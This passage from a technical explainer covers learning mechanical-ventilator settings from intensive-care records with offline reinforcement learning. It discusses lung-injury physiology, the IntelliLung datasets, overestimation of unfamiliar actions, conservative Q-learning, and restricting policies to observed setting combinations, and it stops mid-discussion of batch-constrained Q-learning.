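# Learning ventilator settings from intensive-care records: limits on actions, distribution shift and the choice of reward

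## Ventilator settings and how a policy is learned from records

In invasive mechanical ventilation, a machine pushes gas through a tube in the windpipe into the lungs of a patient who is too ill to take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide alone. About one in three intensive-care patients in the United States needs mechanical ventilation, according to studies cited in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Clinicians choose the machine's settings and revise them over hours and days, and hospital databases record both the settings and the patient's outcome.

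Offline reinforcement learning methods learn a decision rule from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. For ventilators, researchers hope to learn a rule that takes a patient's current measurements and returns settings, which a clinician could then accept or overrule. One of the larger attempts is IntelliLung, an EU-funded project with 15 medical and technical partners. Yousuf, Li and colleagues described the method in a June 2025 preprint, *IntelliLung*. They published a revised version in March 2026 as *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, which reports six settings, compared with two or three in earlier studies. The two versions differ in several numbers; the IntelliLung figures in this section come from the June 2025 preprint.

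### How a ventilator can injure the lung

Ventilator-induced lung injury is damage that a ventilator does to lung tissue. It has no agreed diagnostic criteria, partly because several mechanisms tend to act at once.

One way a ventilator can injure the lungs is by overstretching them. *Ventilator-induced lung injury* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which two groups of animals received about the same airway pressure. The animals that took large breaths developed fluid in the lungs, but those with straps around the chest and abdomen, which kept their breaths small, did not. Airway pressure is therefore a poor guide to harm, which depends on the pressure difference across the lung and the stretch it produces.

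Lungs are also injured when they empty too far. Air sacs that collapse at the end of each breath and reopen at the next damage their own lining and strain the sacs around them. In rats, high airway pressure caused fluid to build up in the lungs when the pressure fell to zero between breaths, but not when experimenters kept it from falling below 10 cmH2O (1 cmH2O is the pressure under one centimetre of water). Li and colleagues also quote an estimate that 30 cmH2O applied to a collapsed region can put a stress of 140 cmH2O on the healthy tissue around it.

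Stretched and torn tissue then releases inflammatory signals, which can travel in the blood and harm other organs. *Ventilator-induced lung injury in rat models* (2025) lists high inspired oxygen as another cause of lung injury, since it can create free radicals that damage tissue.

The best-known remedy is to give smaller breaths. In the ARMA trial, patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe inflammatory failure of the lungs) received either 6 or 12 millilitres of gas per kilogram of ideal body weight with each breath. Mortality was 31% with the smaller breaths and 40% with the larger ones, according to the primer *Management of severe acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2023).

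Six millilitres per kilogram is still not right for everyone. The weight in that formula is an estimate from height and sex, and it stands in for the size of the lungs. In ARDS much of the lung has collapsed or filled with fluid, and the part that still takes air may be small; physiologists speak of a "baby lung". A better guide to its size is compliance, the volume the lungs accept per unit of pressure. Dividing the breath by the compliance gives the driving pressure:

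$$\Delta P = \frac{V_T}{C}$$

Two patients with a predicted weight of 70 kg, both ventilated at 6 ml/kg, each receive 420 ml per breath. The driving pressure is 10 cmH2O if the patient's compliance is 42 ml/cmH2O, but 20 cmH2O if it is 21 ml/cmH2O. Observational studies link driving pressures below 15 cmH2O to better survival, so the same standard volume may be suitable for the first patient and too large for the second.

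The pressure left in the lungs between breaths poses a similar problem. Merola, Battaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury*, explain that raising this pressure helps where collapsed tissue can reopen, but where little can, it mostly overstretches regions that are already open and can hinder the return of blood to the heart.

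The physiological case for tailoring ventilator settings to the patient is good, but the trial evidence is thinner. Merola and colleagues describe the STAMINA trial, which tested limiting driving pressure. Oxygenation and lung mechanics improved, but ventilator-free days did not, and the trial stopped early. In the LIVE study, which matched the strategy to the shape of the lung damage, patients whose damage the clinicians had misclassified did worse. Personalized settings can therefore harm patients when they are based on a wrong assessment, and a computer's assessment can also be wrong.

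### Six settings, one of them a category

IntelliLung works with six settings. The usual values below are rough guides for adults, and they shift with the disease.

| Setting | What it fixes | Unit | Range in the preprint | Usual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control mode | Whether the machine holds volume or pressure constant | none (category) | volume-controlled or pressure-controlled | either |
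| Respiratory rate | Breaths per minute | 1/min | 5–60 | 12–20 in a healthy adult at rest, often more on a ventilator |
| Tidal volume | Gas delivered per breath | ml/kg | 3–12 | 4–8 |
| Driving pressure | Pressure added for each breath | cmH2O | 0–26 | below 15 |
| PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) | Pressure left in the lungs between breaths | cmH2O | 0–20 | 5 is a common start, more if collapsed lung can reopen |
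| FiO2 (fraction of inspired oxygen) | Share of oxygen in the gas | % | 21–100 | 21 is room air; as little as keeps blood oxygen adequate |

The preprint's upper limits are not quite consistent. When it divides the settings into intervals, the upper limit is 40 for driving pressure and 50 for PEEP.

Five of the six settings are continuous, and the sixth, the mode, is either volume control or pressure control. The mode also determines which of the other settings the clinician can set. The clinician sets the tidal volume in volume control and the pressure in pressure control, and the other quantity then depends on the patient's lungs.

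Suppose the first 70 kg patient gets worse and compliance falls overnight from 42 to 21 ml/cmH2O. Volume control keeps the breath at 420 ml, so the driving pressure doubles to 20 cmH2O. Pressure control keeps the driving pressure at 10 cmH2O, so the breath shrinks to 210 ml, or 3 ml/kg, and carbon dioxide builds up. A meta-analysis cited in the review *Severe hypoxemia* (2016) found no difference between the two modes in mortality or pressure injury.

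An action is one complete combination of settings chosen for one time step, such as "volume control, 20 breaths a minute, 6 ml/kg, PEEP 8, 50% oxygen". This example has no entry for driving pressure because volume control doesn't use that setting. Yousuf and colleagues describe giving the unused setting an empty value during training, but they left this rule out of the comparisons they report because it changed the number of possible actions but not the final performance. Real ventilators have controls beyond these six settings. For example, the emergency ventilator in *VEMERS 2.0* (2022) also needs a ratio of inspiration time to expiration time.

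### States, rewards and the value of an action

To learn from such records, researchers treat a stay on the ventilator as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. Time is divided into steps, here of one hour. At each step $t$, the patient is in a state $s_t$, the list of current measurements, and the clinician takes an action $a_t$. The reward $r_t$ is a number that measures how well the hour went. The patient then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$.

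A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps a state to an action or to a probability for each action. The behaviour policy is the clinicians' own pattern of choices in the data. The aim is to learn a policy that collects more reward over the whole stay, with later rewards counting a little less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. IntelliLung uses 0.99 per hour, so a reward 69 hours away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 97 hours away counts 38% as much.

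The Q-value is the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Everything after the first term is itself a Q-value, one hour later and discounted once. That gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\,\right]$$

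Here $s'$ is the next state. The equation is useful because it splits a question about a whole stay into many questions about single hours, and the records contain hourly data.

An invented patient shows how it works. The reward is a simplified form of the preprint's: seven measurements carry weights that add up to 12, the hour earns the share of that weight that lies within safe limits, and every hour on the ventilator costs 1. (The preprint adds a term for ventilator-free days, the days alive and off the machine within a fixed window.)

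At hour 0 the patient is short of oxygen, has too much carbon dioxide in the blood (60 mmHg) and has a heart rate of 115. These values are part of $s_0$. The clinician chooses the action given above: volume control, 20 breaths, 6 ml/kg, PEEP 8, 50% oxygen. An hour later most measurements are within limits, but carbon dioxide is still too high at 57 (limit 55, weight 2), and so is the heart rate at 112 (limit 109, weight 1). The measurements within limits are worth 9 of the 12 points, so $r_0 = 9/12 - 1 = -0.25$.

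The clinician raises the rate to 24 breaths a minute and leaves the other settings unchanged. By hour 2, carbon dioxide has fallen to 52 and only the heart rate is out of range, so $r_1 = 11/12 - 1 \approx -0.08$.

Suppose the current estimate for everything after hour 2 is −5. Working backwards:

$$Q(s_1,a_1) \approx -0.08 + 0.99 \times (-5) = -5.03$$

$$Q(s_0,a_0) \approx -0.25 + 0.99 \times (-5.03) = -5.23$$

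The −5 comes from a critic, usually a neural network, and is only a guess at first. Training takes recorded hours, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each, moves the critic's output a little towards the result, and repeats this many times (400,000 update steps for one of the preprint's methods). With enough repetition, what happened at the end of a stay affects the critic's estimates for the early hours. Two hours from one patient are very little evidence, and the expectation in the equation stands for an average over many similar cases.

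The calculation above used the action the clinician took at hour 1, so it estimates the value of the clinicians' policy. To value a different policy, the algorithm replaces that action with the one the new policy would choose. Suppose the new policy chooses pressure control with a driving pressure of 12 in state $s_1$. This patient never received that setting, so the critic must estimate its value from other patients, and if few of them were similar, the estimate can be far too high.

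### The IntelliLung records

Yousuf and colleagues combined three databases available to researchers through the PhysioNet repository: MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States, and HiRID from Europe. They kept adults with at least 4 hours of ventilation.

| Database | Patients | Episodes | Hours of ventilation | Mean hours per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1,538 | 1,616 | 154,296 | 95 |
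| eICU | 5,678 | 5,804 | 678,740 | 117 |
| HiRID | 5,356 | 5,531 | 419,469 | 76 |
| Total | 12,572 | 12,951 | 1,252,505 | 97 |

An episode is one unbroken period on the ventilator, and a gap of 6 hours or more in the ventilation data ends it. Dividing the total hours by the number of episodes gives a mean length of about 97 hours, or four days. The typical episode is probably shorter, since a few very long ones can raise the mean. More than half of the hours come from eICU, so anything peculiar to its hospitals strongly affects the result.

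The preprint describes a state with 26 variables but lists only 25. These cover blood pressure and heart rate, blood gases, salts and blood counts, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, the observed tidal volume and airway pressure, and age, sex, weight and height. The lists omit PEEP and inspired oxygen. This is a problem because a Markov decision process needs the state to include all past information that helps predict what happens next. Two patients with the same blood oxygen are in very different condition if one is breathing 30% oxygen and the other 90%. Compliance also can't be calculated from the listed airway pressure and tidal volume without PEEP.

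Each variable has one value per hour. When the records held several, the team chose one by rules of clinical relevance or, where no rule applied, took the median. When the records held none, the team carried the last value forward, so some hourly values are not new measurements. The share of such values matters, and work by Liu and colleagues on two of the same databases suggests it can be large. In their eICU sample, two thirds of patients had gaps to fill, and for the median patient in that group, 87% of the data were filled in. They used different variables and longer time steps, so the figure does not transfer directly.

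Missing data also affect which patients are in the sample. Yousuf and colleagues excluded patients who were missing any required variable. Their sample had 1,538 patients from MIMIC-IV, while Liu and colleagues had 5,105 from the same database, even though they required at least 24 hours of ventilation. The exclusion rule is a likely reason for the difference, and it would favour patients whom staff monitored closely.

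The team trained on 80% of the data and held back 20% for testing, with similar episode lengths and death rates in both sets. They split the data by patient, so no patient appears in both sets. Splitting by hour would have put neighbouring hours of one stay in both, and a model could then score well by recognising the patient.

Researchers use old records because the usual method of reinforcement learning, trial and error, is too dangerous to use on patients. The program would find out that a setting is bad by using it on someone. In ARMA, death rates under two values of one setting differed by nine per hundred patients. Randomised trials accept risks of that size, but they compare a few treatments that doctors already consider defensible, under ethical review and with rules for stopping early. A program exploring six settings at once would have to try, on thousands of patients, combinations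 that no doctor would defend, and wait days to learn each outcome.

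## Why a learned policy may choose untested combinations of settings

Nobody tries a policy's settings on patients while the computer learns from old records, so nothing corrects the critic when it overrates a setting. Its overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the algorithm searches for actions with high estimated values, whether the action is good or the estimate is wrong.

### From a guess to a training target

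The usual way to learn a better policy than the one in the records is Q-learning. For each recorded hour, it computes a target for the critic:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This is the Bellman equation with the clinician's next action replaced by the action $a'$ that has the highest estimated value. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the records, but the value of $a'$ comes from the critic, and $a'$ may be an action that no similar patient ever received.

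For the invented patient from the previous section, the critic returns a value at hour 2 for every available combination of settings. If many similar patients received a combination, its value reflects their outcomes. If few or none received it, the value depends on how the network extrapolates from other combinations, and it may be much too low or much too high. Values that are too low do little damage, because the algorithm uses the highest value. It puts that value into the target for hour 1 and moves the critic towards that target. If the highest value is too high, it inflates the value for hour 1, which then enters the target for hour 0.

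Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. The most obvious cause is missing data. Sparse data can also mislead. If only three patients received a setting and all three happened to improve, the critic learns that improvement is certain. Training also gives every record equal weight, so the network fits best for the settings clinicians used often, which may not be the ones the new policy chooses.

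Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to correct overestimates, because the program tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. A program that learns only from a fixed set of records can't try the action, so its estimate stays high.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed this on a simulated hopping robot. Two programs learned with the same algorithm from the same data, but only one of them chose the movements that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first program's stayed stable. A program that learned from a large, deliberately diverse collection of data still had unstable estimates and performed poorly.

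Of the tests, the one with expert data is the most like learning from hospital records. The program learned from a million steps by a skilled controller, soon began to make movements the expert would not have made, and failed. Expert data contain few bad actions, so they provide little evidence of how bad those actions are. Intensive-care records probably have the same gap, since clinicians avoid settings they expect to harm the patient.

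The problem also occurs when a program chooses from a short list of actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which used Atari video games, existing algorithms did worse than the policy that generated their data.

### The best of many noisy estimates

Suppose that at hour 2 every combination of settings is equally good, with a true value of −5. The critic's estimates scatter around −5 with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The choice makes no difference to the patient, so the correct answer is −5. The expected maximum over $n$ actions is higher:

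$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] = -5 + \sigma\, m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows with $n$, the number of actions, which varies widely between ventilator studies. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divided three settings into seven intervals each. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used five settings. The June 2025 IntelliLung preprint uses six settings, with 26,880 possible combinations, of which 1,870 occur in the records.

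| Set of actions | Number of actions | Expected overestimate, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kondrup and colleagues, three settings | 343 | 2.9 |
| IntelliLung preprint, combinations in the records | 1,870 | 3.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, five settings | 13,440 | 3.9 |
| IntelliLung preprint, all combinations | 26,880 | 4.1 |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the highest estimate among 1,870 equally good actions is about −3.3. The target for hour 1 then becomes −0.08 + 0.99 × (−3.3) = −3.35, when it should be −5.03.

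Making the list 14 times as long raises the overestimate only from 3.4 to 4.1. Differences in how noisy the estimates are matter more. Suppose 170 of the 1,870 combinations are common, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other 1,700 are rare, and theirs have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-looking common combination then seems about 0.27 better than it is, and the best-looking rare one about 1.7 better. The algorithm will therefore almost always choose a rare combination, even though the rare combinations are no better than the common ones.

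Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A network gives similar values to similar settings, so there are effectively fewer separate estimates, and the overestimate from this source is smaller. But shared errors can raise the values of a whole group of neighbouring settings at once.

Double Q-learning, a well-known remedy for overestimation, uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. If the networks' errors were independent, the second would have no particular tendency to overestimate the action chosen with the first. But when both learn from the same records, they lack the same data and are likely to make similar errors.

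Kondrup and colleagues applied Double DQN, a deep-network form of this method, to the MIMIC-III database. They scored survival to 90 days as +1 and death as −1, so no true return could exceed 1. But they estimated the policy's average return at above 1, and higher still for patients with at least one extreme measurement. The policy chose PEEP values as high as 15 cmH2O, which physicians rarely used, and it often chose tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg. For a 70 kg patient, that is more than a litre per breath, about twice the upper end of the usual range.

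Kondrup and colleagues added conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the records. The estimated return stayed below 1, and most recommended settings fell within the usual ranges. Because they built the second program on the first, this is fairly good evidence that overestimation caused the strange settings, though they only suggest it. Yu and colleagues also found that Double DQN overestimated returns for unusual patients.

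### How the error grows over a stay

An error at one hour carries over to the hours before it. Write $e(s,a)$ for the estimated value minus the true value, and $b(s,a)$ for the new error that arises at one step. In the simplest case, where the program stores a separate value for every state and action, the analysis by Fujimoto and colleagues gives a relation of this form:

$$e(s,a) = b(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[e(s',a')\right]$$

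If every step adds the same error $b$, the total over $n$ remaining steps is

$$e = b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With IntelliLung's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the total error approaches $100b$ as the stay gets longer. It is about $21b$ with one day left and $62b$ with 97 hours left, the mean length of an episode. An hourly error of 0.05 is smaller than the example's 0.08 penalty for an abnormal heart rate, but over 97 hours it adds about 3.1 to the estimate. Real errors vary in size and sign, so they rarely accumulate this steadily, but choosing the maximum at every step pushes them upward.

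A lower discount factor limits how much the error grows. Kondrup and colleagues used 0.75 with four-hour steps, which caps the accumulated error at 4 times the error per step, but their Double DQN estimates were still too high. This discount factor also makes a reward one day later count only 18% as much as an immediate one.

### What ventilator settings add

Each additional setting multiplies the number of combinations. The preprint does not spell out the multiplication behind 26,880, but its intervals reproduce the figure if tidal volume and driving pressure each have an extra value for "unused":

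$$2 \times 7 \times 10 \times 8 \times 6 \times 4 = 26{,}880$$

The factors stand for mode, respiratory rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and inspired oxygen. The 1.25 million recorded hours average about 47 per combination, but 25,010 combinations have none, and the hours for the rest come from patients in very different states.

Each mode leaves either tidal volume or driving pressure unused, so by the count above only 2,688 of the 26,880 combinations, a tenth, make sense on a real machine. A combination may be missing from the records because the mode excludes it, so its absence alone doesn't show that it is dangerous. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because they kept only pressure-controlled ventilation.

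Clinicians also adjust some settings together, as in ARDS, where they commonly raise both PEEP and inspired oxygen and treatment protocols pair the two. The records then contain many hours with both low and many with both high, but few with one low and the other high. If patients did well after an increase in both, the records provide little evidence of which increase helped, but the critic still returns a value for combinations of one low and one high setting.

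Continuous settings bring a further difficulty, because there is no list to search. Many methods train a second network, the actor, to output the settings. Its parameters $\phi$ change in whatever direction raises the critic's value:

$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s, \pi_\phi(s))\right]$$

Suppose the records for one kind of patient cover tidal volumes from 6 to 8 ml/kg, and the critic has learned a value of −5.4 at 8 and −5.0 at 6. If it continues that slope in a straight line, its estimate at 3 ml/kg is −4.4. Because the estimate keeps rising as the volume falls, the actor chooses 3, the lowest volume IntelliLung allows. Carbon dioxide may build up in the patient well before the volume gets that low, but the critic has no records in that range from which to learn this. A neural network may extend the pattern in some other shape, but the actor will still move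 toward settings with higher estimates.

### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

A common way to check a learned policy is to compare its histogram of each setting with the clinicians'. This can reveal tidal volumes of 15 ml/kg, but it can miss a policy that chooses ordinary values in the wrong combination or for the wrong patient.

Imagine that half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and that clinicians treat everyone in a group alike:

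| Who chooses | Mildly ill patients | Severely ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | PEEP 5, 40% oxygen | PEEP 14, 80% oxygen |
| Policy A | PEEP 5, 80% oxygen | PEEP 14, 40% oxygen |
| Policy B | PEEP 14, 80% oxygen | PEEP 5, 40% oxygen |

The records and both policies have the same histograms for PEEP and for oxygen, but Policy A uses only pairs of settings that never occur in the records. Policy B uses only pairs that do occur, and a chart of its pairs would match the records, but it assigns them to the wrong patients. Severely ill patients could run short of oxygen while mildly ill patients receive more pressure and oxygen than they need.

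The histograms show the marginal distribution of each setting, $p(a_i)$, while a chart of complete combinations shows the joint distribution, $p(a)$. Support for a recommendation depends on the distribution of combinations given the patient's state, $p(a \mid s)$, which is much harder to estimate because few patients share exactly the same state. Support also depends on which variables the state includes, and IntelliLung's listed state omits current PEEP and inspired oxygen.

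In their preprint, Yousuf and colleagues plotted histograms of tidal volume for the clinicians and the learned policies, and these looked similar. They then computed a coverage score, which is higher when a policy's actions are more likely under a model fitted to the clinicians' data. For tidal volume, the score was −11.77 for HybridIQL and −167.77 for HybridEDAC, two methods that work directly with mixed settings. The scores for inspired oxygen were close, at 4.27 and 3.74, so the large difference that the histograms had not shown was specific to tidal volume.

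It is hard to judge how bad a score of −167.77 is, because the preprint gives no score for the clinicians' own choices. The scores rank the policies but don't establish where an acceptable range would end. The state also includes the patient's observed tidal volume, which probably lets the model predict the clinician's setting closely. If so, even a sensible change of volume would look improbable. The low score is therefore good evidence that HybridEDAC departs from what clinicians usually do for similar patients, but much weaker evidence that its settings would harm anyone.

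### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Studies of learned ventilator policies use "safe" and "unsafe" for at least three things: whether the records support an action, whether it follows clinical guidelines, and whether it harms the patient.

An action is unsupported when few or no similar patients received it, so its effect is unknown and could be terrible or an improvement. Suppose a hospital had given every patient with ARDS 12 ml/kg per breath. A policy trained on its records would have no support for 6 ml/kg, although the ARMA trial found fewer deaths with the smaller breaths. Yousuf and colleagues argue that removing unrecorded combinations removes dangerous ones, since clinicians avoid them, and give the example of tidal volume and inspired oxygen both set too low. That is plausible for this example, but removing all unrecorded combinations would also remove good ones that nobody has tried.

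Clinical practice often falls short of guidelines. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which only about 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. Records like these contain many examples of settings outside the guidelines. The IntelliLung preprint acknowledges that its methods may still propose unsafe actions if the data contain them.

Yu and colleagues also tested policies on 98 computer models of patients. They checked whether each policy kept blood oxygen adequate, carbon dioxide no higher than 60 mmHg and peak airway pressure no higher than 35 cmH2O. A policy based on clinicians' recorded choices met all three requirements in 44% of cases, while Double DQN did so in 22%. The conservative method of Kondrup and colleagues, which penalizes unfamiliar actions, reached 35%. The penalty helped, but the policy still met the requirements less often than the one based on clinicians'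 choices.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) reports a more favourable result for Double DQN. In the paper's patient simulator, Double DQN met guidelines for removing the breathing tube more often than physicians' policies did, especially for severely ill patients. Overestimation therefore doesn't guarantee a bad score on every measure. Both results depend on how well the simulator predicts a patient's response to unfamiliar settings, and a simulator fitted to hospital records would lack data on the same settings as the critic.

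A setting harms a patient if it leads to a worse outcome than an alternative would have. Even a common setting that complies with a guideline can cause harm. For example, a standard 6 ml/kg breath may be too large for a patient with stiff lungs. The patient's record cannot show whether a smaller breath would have been better, because it only contains what happened with the breath that was given. Estimating harm requires comparing patients who received different settings, but in ordinary records those patients usually also differed in how ill they were to begin with.

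## First view: use bins, allow only observed combinations and score each setting separately

Limiting a policy's options is one way to keep it close to the records. Researchers divide each continuous setting into intervals, or bins, so that a PEEP of 9 and a PEEP of 11 both become "8 to 12". This makes the list of possible actions finite, so they can count how often clinicians used each action and remove the ones never used.

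Bins also fit the way clinicians choose settings. The June 2025 IntelliLung preprint points out that clinicians are used to picking a value from a range, and that a standard ARDS protocol gives ranges for PEEP and oxygen. Clinicians on the project chose the bin edges from their own practice, using steps of 1 ml/kg for tidal volume, mostly 4 cmH2O for PEEP, and about 20 percentage points for oxygen.

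Rules about bins are easy to write and challenge. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), which combines measurements with clinical notes, still uses binned settings and 4-hour steps. Its reward includes a penalty for choosing any of the upper bins for tidal volume or oxygen. A doctor who thinks the oxygen limit is too strict can see which number to change.

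Binning loses detail. The preprint's top bin for respiratory rate runs from 35 to 60 breaths a minute, and its lowest oxygen bin covers everything from room air to 40%. Bin width also affects which combinations count as observed. If the bins are wide enough, clinicians have used nearly every combination, but patients in the same bin received quite different treatment. A ventilator has to be set to a specific number, so someone must convert the bin back into one, which can again move the policy away from the settings in the records.

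### VentAI and DeepVent

In 2021, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues published VentAI, an early and much-cited system of this kind. They developed it on 11,943 ventilation events from intensive-care records to choose tidal volume, PEEP and inspired oxygen every 4 hours. All of these events were volume-controlled, so VentAI did not choose the ventilation mode. They estimated a return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for the clinicians. VentAI picked tidal volumes between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg about three times as often as the clinicians did, which fits the trial evidence for smaller breaths. But nobody treated a patient with VentAI, and the accuracy of the 83.3 depends on the method used to estimate it from old records.

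DeepVent is the name of the conservative Q-learning program by Kondrup and colleagues described earlier. It controls the same three settings as VentAI. Its reward for 90-day survival gives the algorithm very little to learn from, because it comes only at the end of a stay. Kondrup and colleagues therefore added a reward at every step from a modified APACHE II score, a standard measure of how ill an intensive-care patient is, on which higher is worse. If $A_t$ is the score at step $t$, the added reward is the improvement as a share of the score's whole range:

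$$r_t = \frac{A_t - A_{t+1}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

If the scores span 30 points and a patient's score falls from 20 to 17, that step earns 0.1. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to the difference between the first and last scores, divided by 30. Keeping a patient on the ventilator longer therefore doesn't by itself earn extra reward, and the step rewards can't total more than 1, the reward for survival.

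DeepVent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.75 per step, so survival three days away counts only 0.6% as much as an immediate reward. Early in a long stay, the APACHE II term therefore supplies nearly all of the signal, and the policy depends on how well short-term changes in that score predict survival.

Kondrup and colleagues estimated a higher return for DeepVent than for the physicians. They partly credit conservative Q-learning for keeping DeepVent's settings mostly within the usual ranges, and it has this effect because of its loss function.

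### How conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates

Ordinary Q-learning trains the critic to match the Bellman target $y$. Conservative Q-learning keeps that term and adds a penalty:

$$L(Q) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

Both averages run over recorded hours, so $a$ is always what the clinician did, while $a'$ runs over every action on the list.

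- The squared term pulls the estimate for the recorded action towards its target, as before.
- The logarithm is a soft maximum, as the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes it. It lies close to the highest value on the list, so reducing it mostly lowers whichever actions look best.
- The subtracted $Q(s,a)$ works in the other direction and raises the estimate for the recorded action.
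- The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the critic assigns three combinations the values −5, −5 and −3, and the clinician chose the first, the soft maximum is −2.76 and the penalty is −2.76 − (−5) = 2.24. A small training step on the penalty raises the first combination's value with weight 0.89. It lowers the second's with weight 0.11 and the third's, which is suspiciously high, with weight 0.79.

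If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, and the target stays fixed, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows where the two forces balance:

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the share of clinicians' choices that went to action $a$, and $\sigma$ is the share the action would get if the policy chose in proportion to $e^{Q}$. An action with $\sigma$ of 5% ends up with a value $4\alpha$ below the target if clinicians chose it 1% of the time, and $0.75\alpha$ above the target if they chose it 20% of the time. If clinicians never took an action in that state, its value keeps falling because there is no recorded target to counter the decrease.

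The size of the reduction depends on how rare an action is and has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. A rare but excellent treatment loses as much as a rare and harmful one with the same target and the same shares. With a large $\alpha$ the policy mostly imitates clinicians, and with a small one the old overestimates return. There is no agreed value: the IntelliLung preprint used 10, while a machine-written summary of the revised paper by Yousuf and colleagues gives 0.1. (Revised figures in the rest of this section come from that summary, so they carry more doubt than the preprint's.)

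### What the restricted list removes

Conservative Q-learning discourages unfamiliar actions, and IntelliLung's binned method also removes them, keeping only the combinations of settings that occur in the data. This cuts the preprint's list from 26,880 combinations to 1,870, though most of the reduction has nothing to do with clinical judgment.

The full count includes a "null" bin for tidal volume, on top of its 9 real bins, and another for driving pressure, on top of its 7. In volume control, driving pressure must be null, so the bins for respiratory rate, tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen allow 7 × 9 × 6 × 4 = 1,512 combinations. In pressure control, tidal volume must be null, which leaves 7 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 1,176, for a total of 2,688 across both modes.

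| Filter | Combinations left | Combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26,880 | – |
| Mode rules | 2,688 | 24,192 |
| Mode rules and the records | 1,870 | 818 |

If all 1,870 surviving combinations follow the mode rules, about 97% of the deleted combinations contradict the ventilator's modes. The other 818 were deleted because they did not appear in the records, and they make up about 30% of all combinations consistent with a mode. The preprint's reported comparisons left out the null bins, so the policies in those comparisons probably chose from a longer list of combinations.

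The revised paper starts from 18,144 combinations. Keeping only observed ones leaves 53.6%, and also applying the mode rules leaves 6.9%, or about 1,250. The starting figure equals 2 × 7 × 9 × 6 × 6 × 4, which would mean no null bins and one fewer bin for driving pressure. If so, the mode rules alone would leave 2,520 combinations, and keeping only observed ones would remove about half of these, compared with 30% in the preprint. The small change to the bins doesn't explain this difference, so the data processing may have changed too.

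Allowing only observed combinations rules out fewer options when there are fewer settings. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) used three settings with 196 possible combinations, of which 164 (84%) occurred in the data.

### One patient is enough

The preprint's code allows every combination that appears in the data, however rarely, and offers the same list for every patient. If one patient received a combination for one hour, the policy may recommend it to anyone, a weakness in the restriction that the counts don't show. A typing error could also add a combination to the list if the value was plausible enough to survive data cleaning.

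One case says almost nothing about safety. If $n$ patients received a treatment and all of them survived, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 95% for one patient and 5.8% for 50, and even the lower figure assumes that the 50 resemble the next patient to get the treatment. Requiring a minimum number of patients per combination would be an easy improvement, though it would also remove more combinations that are merely unusual.

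Requiring a minimum count for each combination wouldn't stop a policy from choosing settings suited to a different kind of patient. PEEP 5 with 40% oxygen is common for mildly ill patients, so the filter would also allow it for severely ill patients. The policy in the earlier example, which swaps the two groups' treatments, would pass this filter unchanged.

Other methods let the list depend on the patient. Liu and colleagues used batch-constrained Q-learning for their ventilator policy. In the version of this method for lists of actions, a model first estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each action in the current state. The policy may then consider only actions whose probability is at least some fraction $\tau$ of the most likely one's:

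$$\mathcal{A}(s) = \left\{ a : \frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \hat\pi_b(a' \mid s)} \ge \tau \right\}$$

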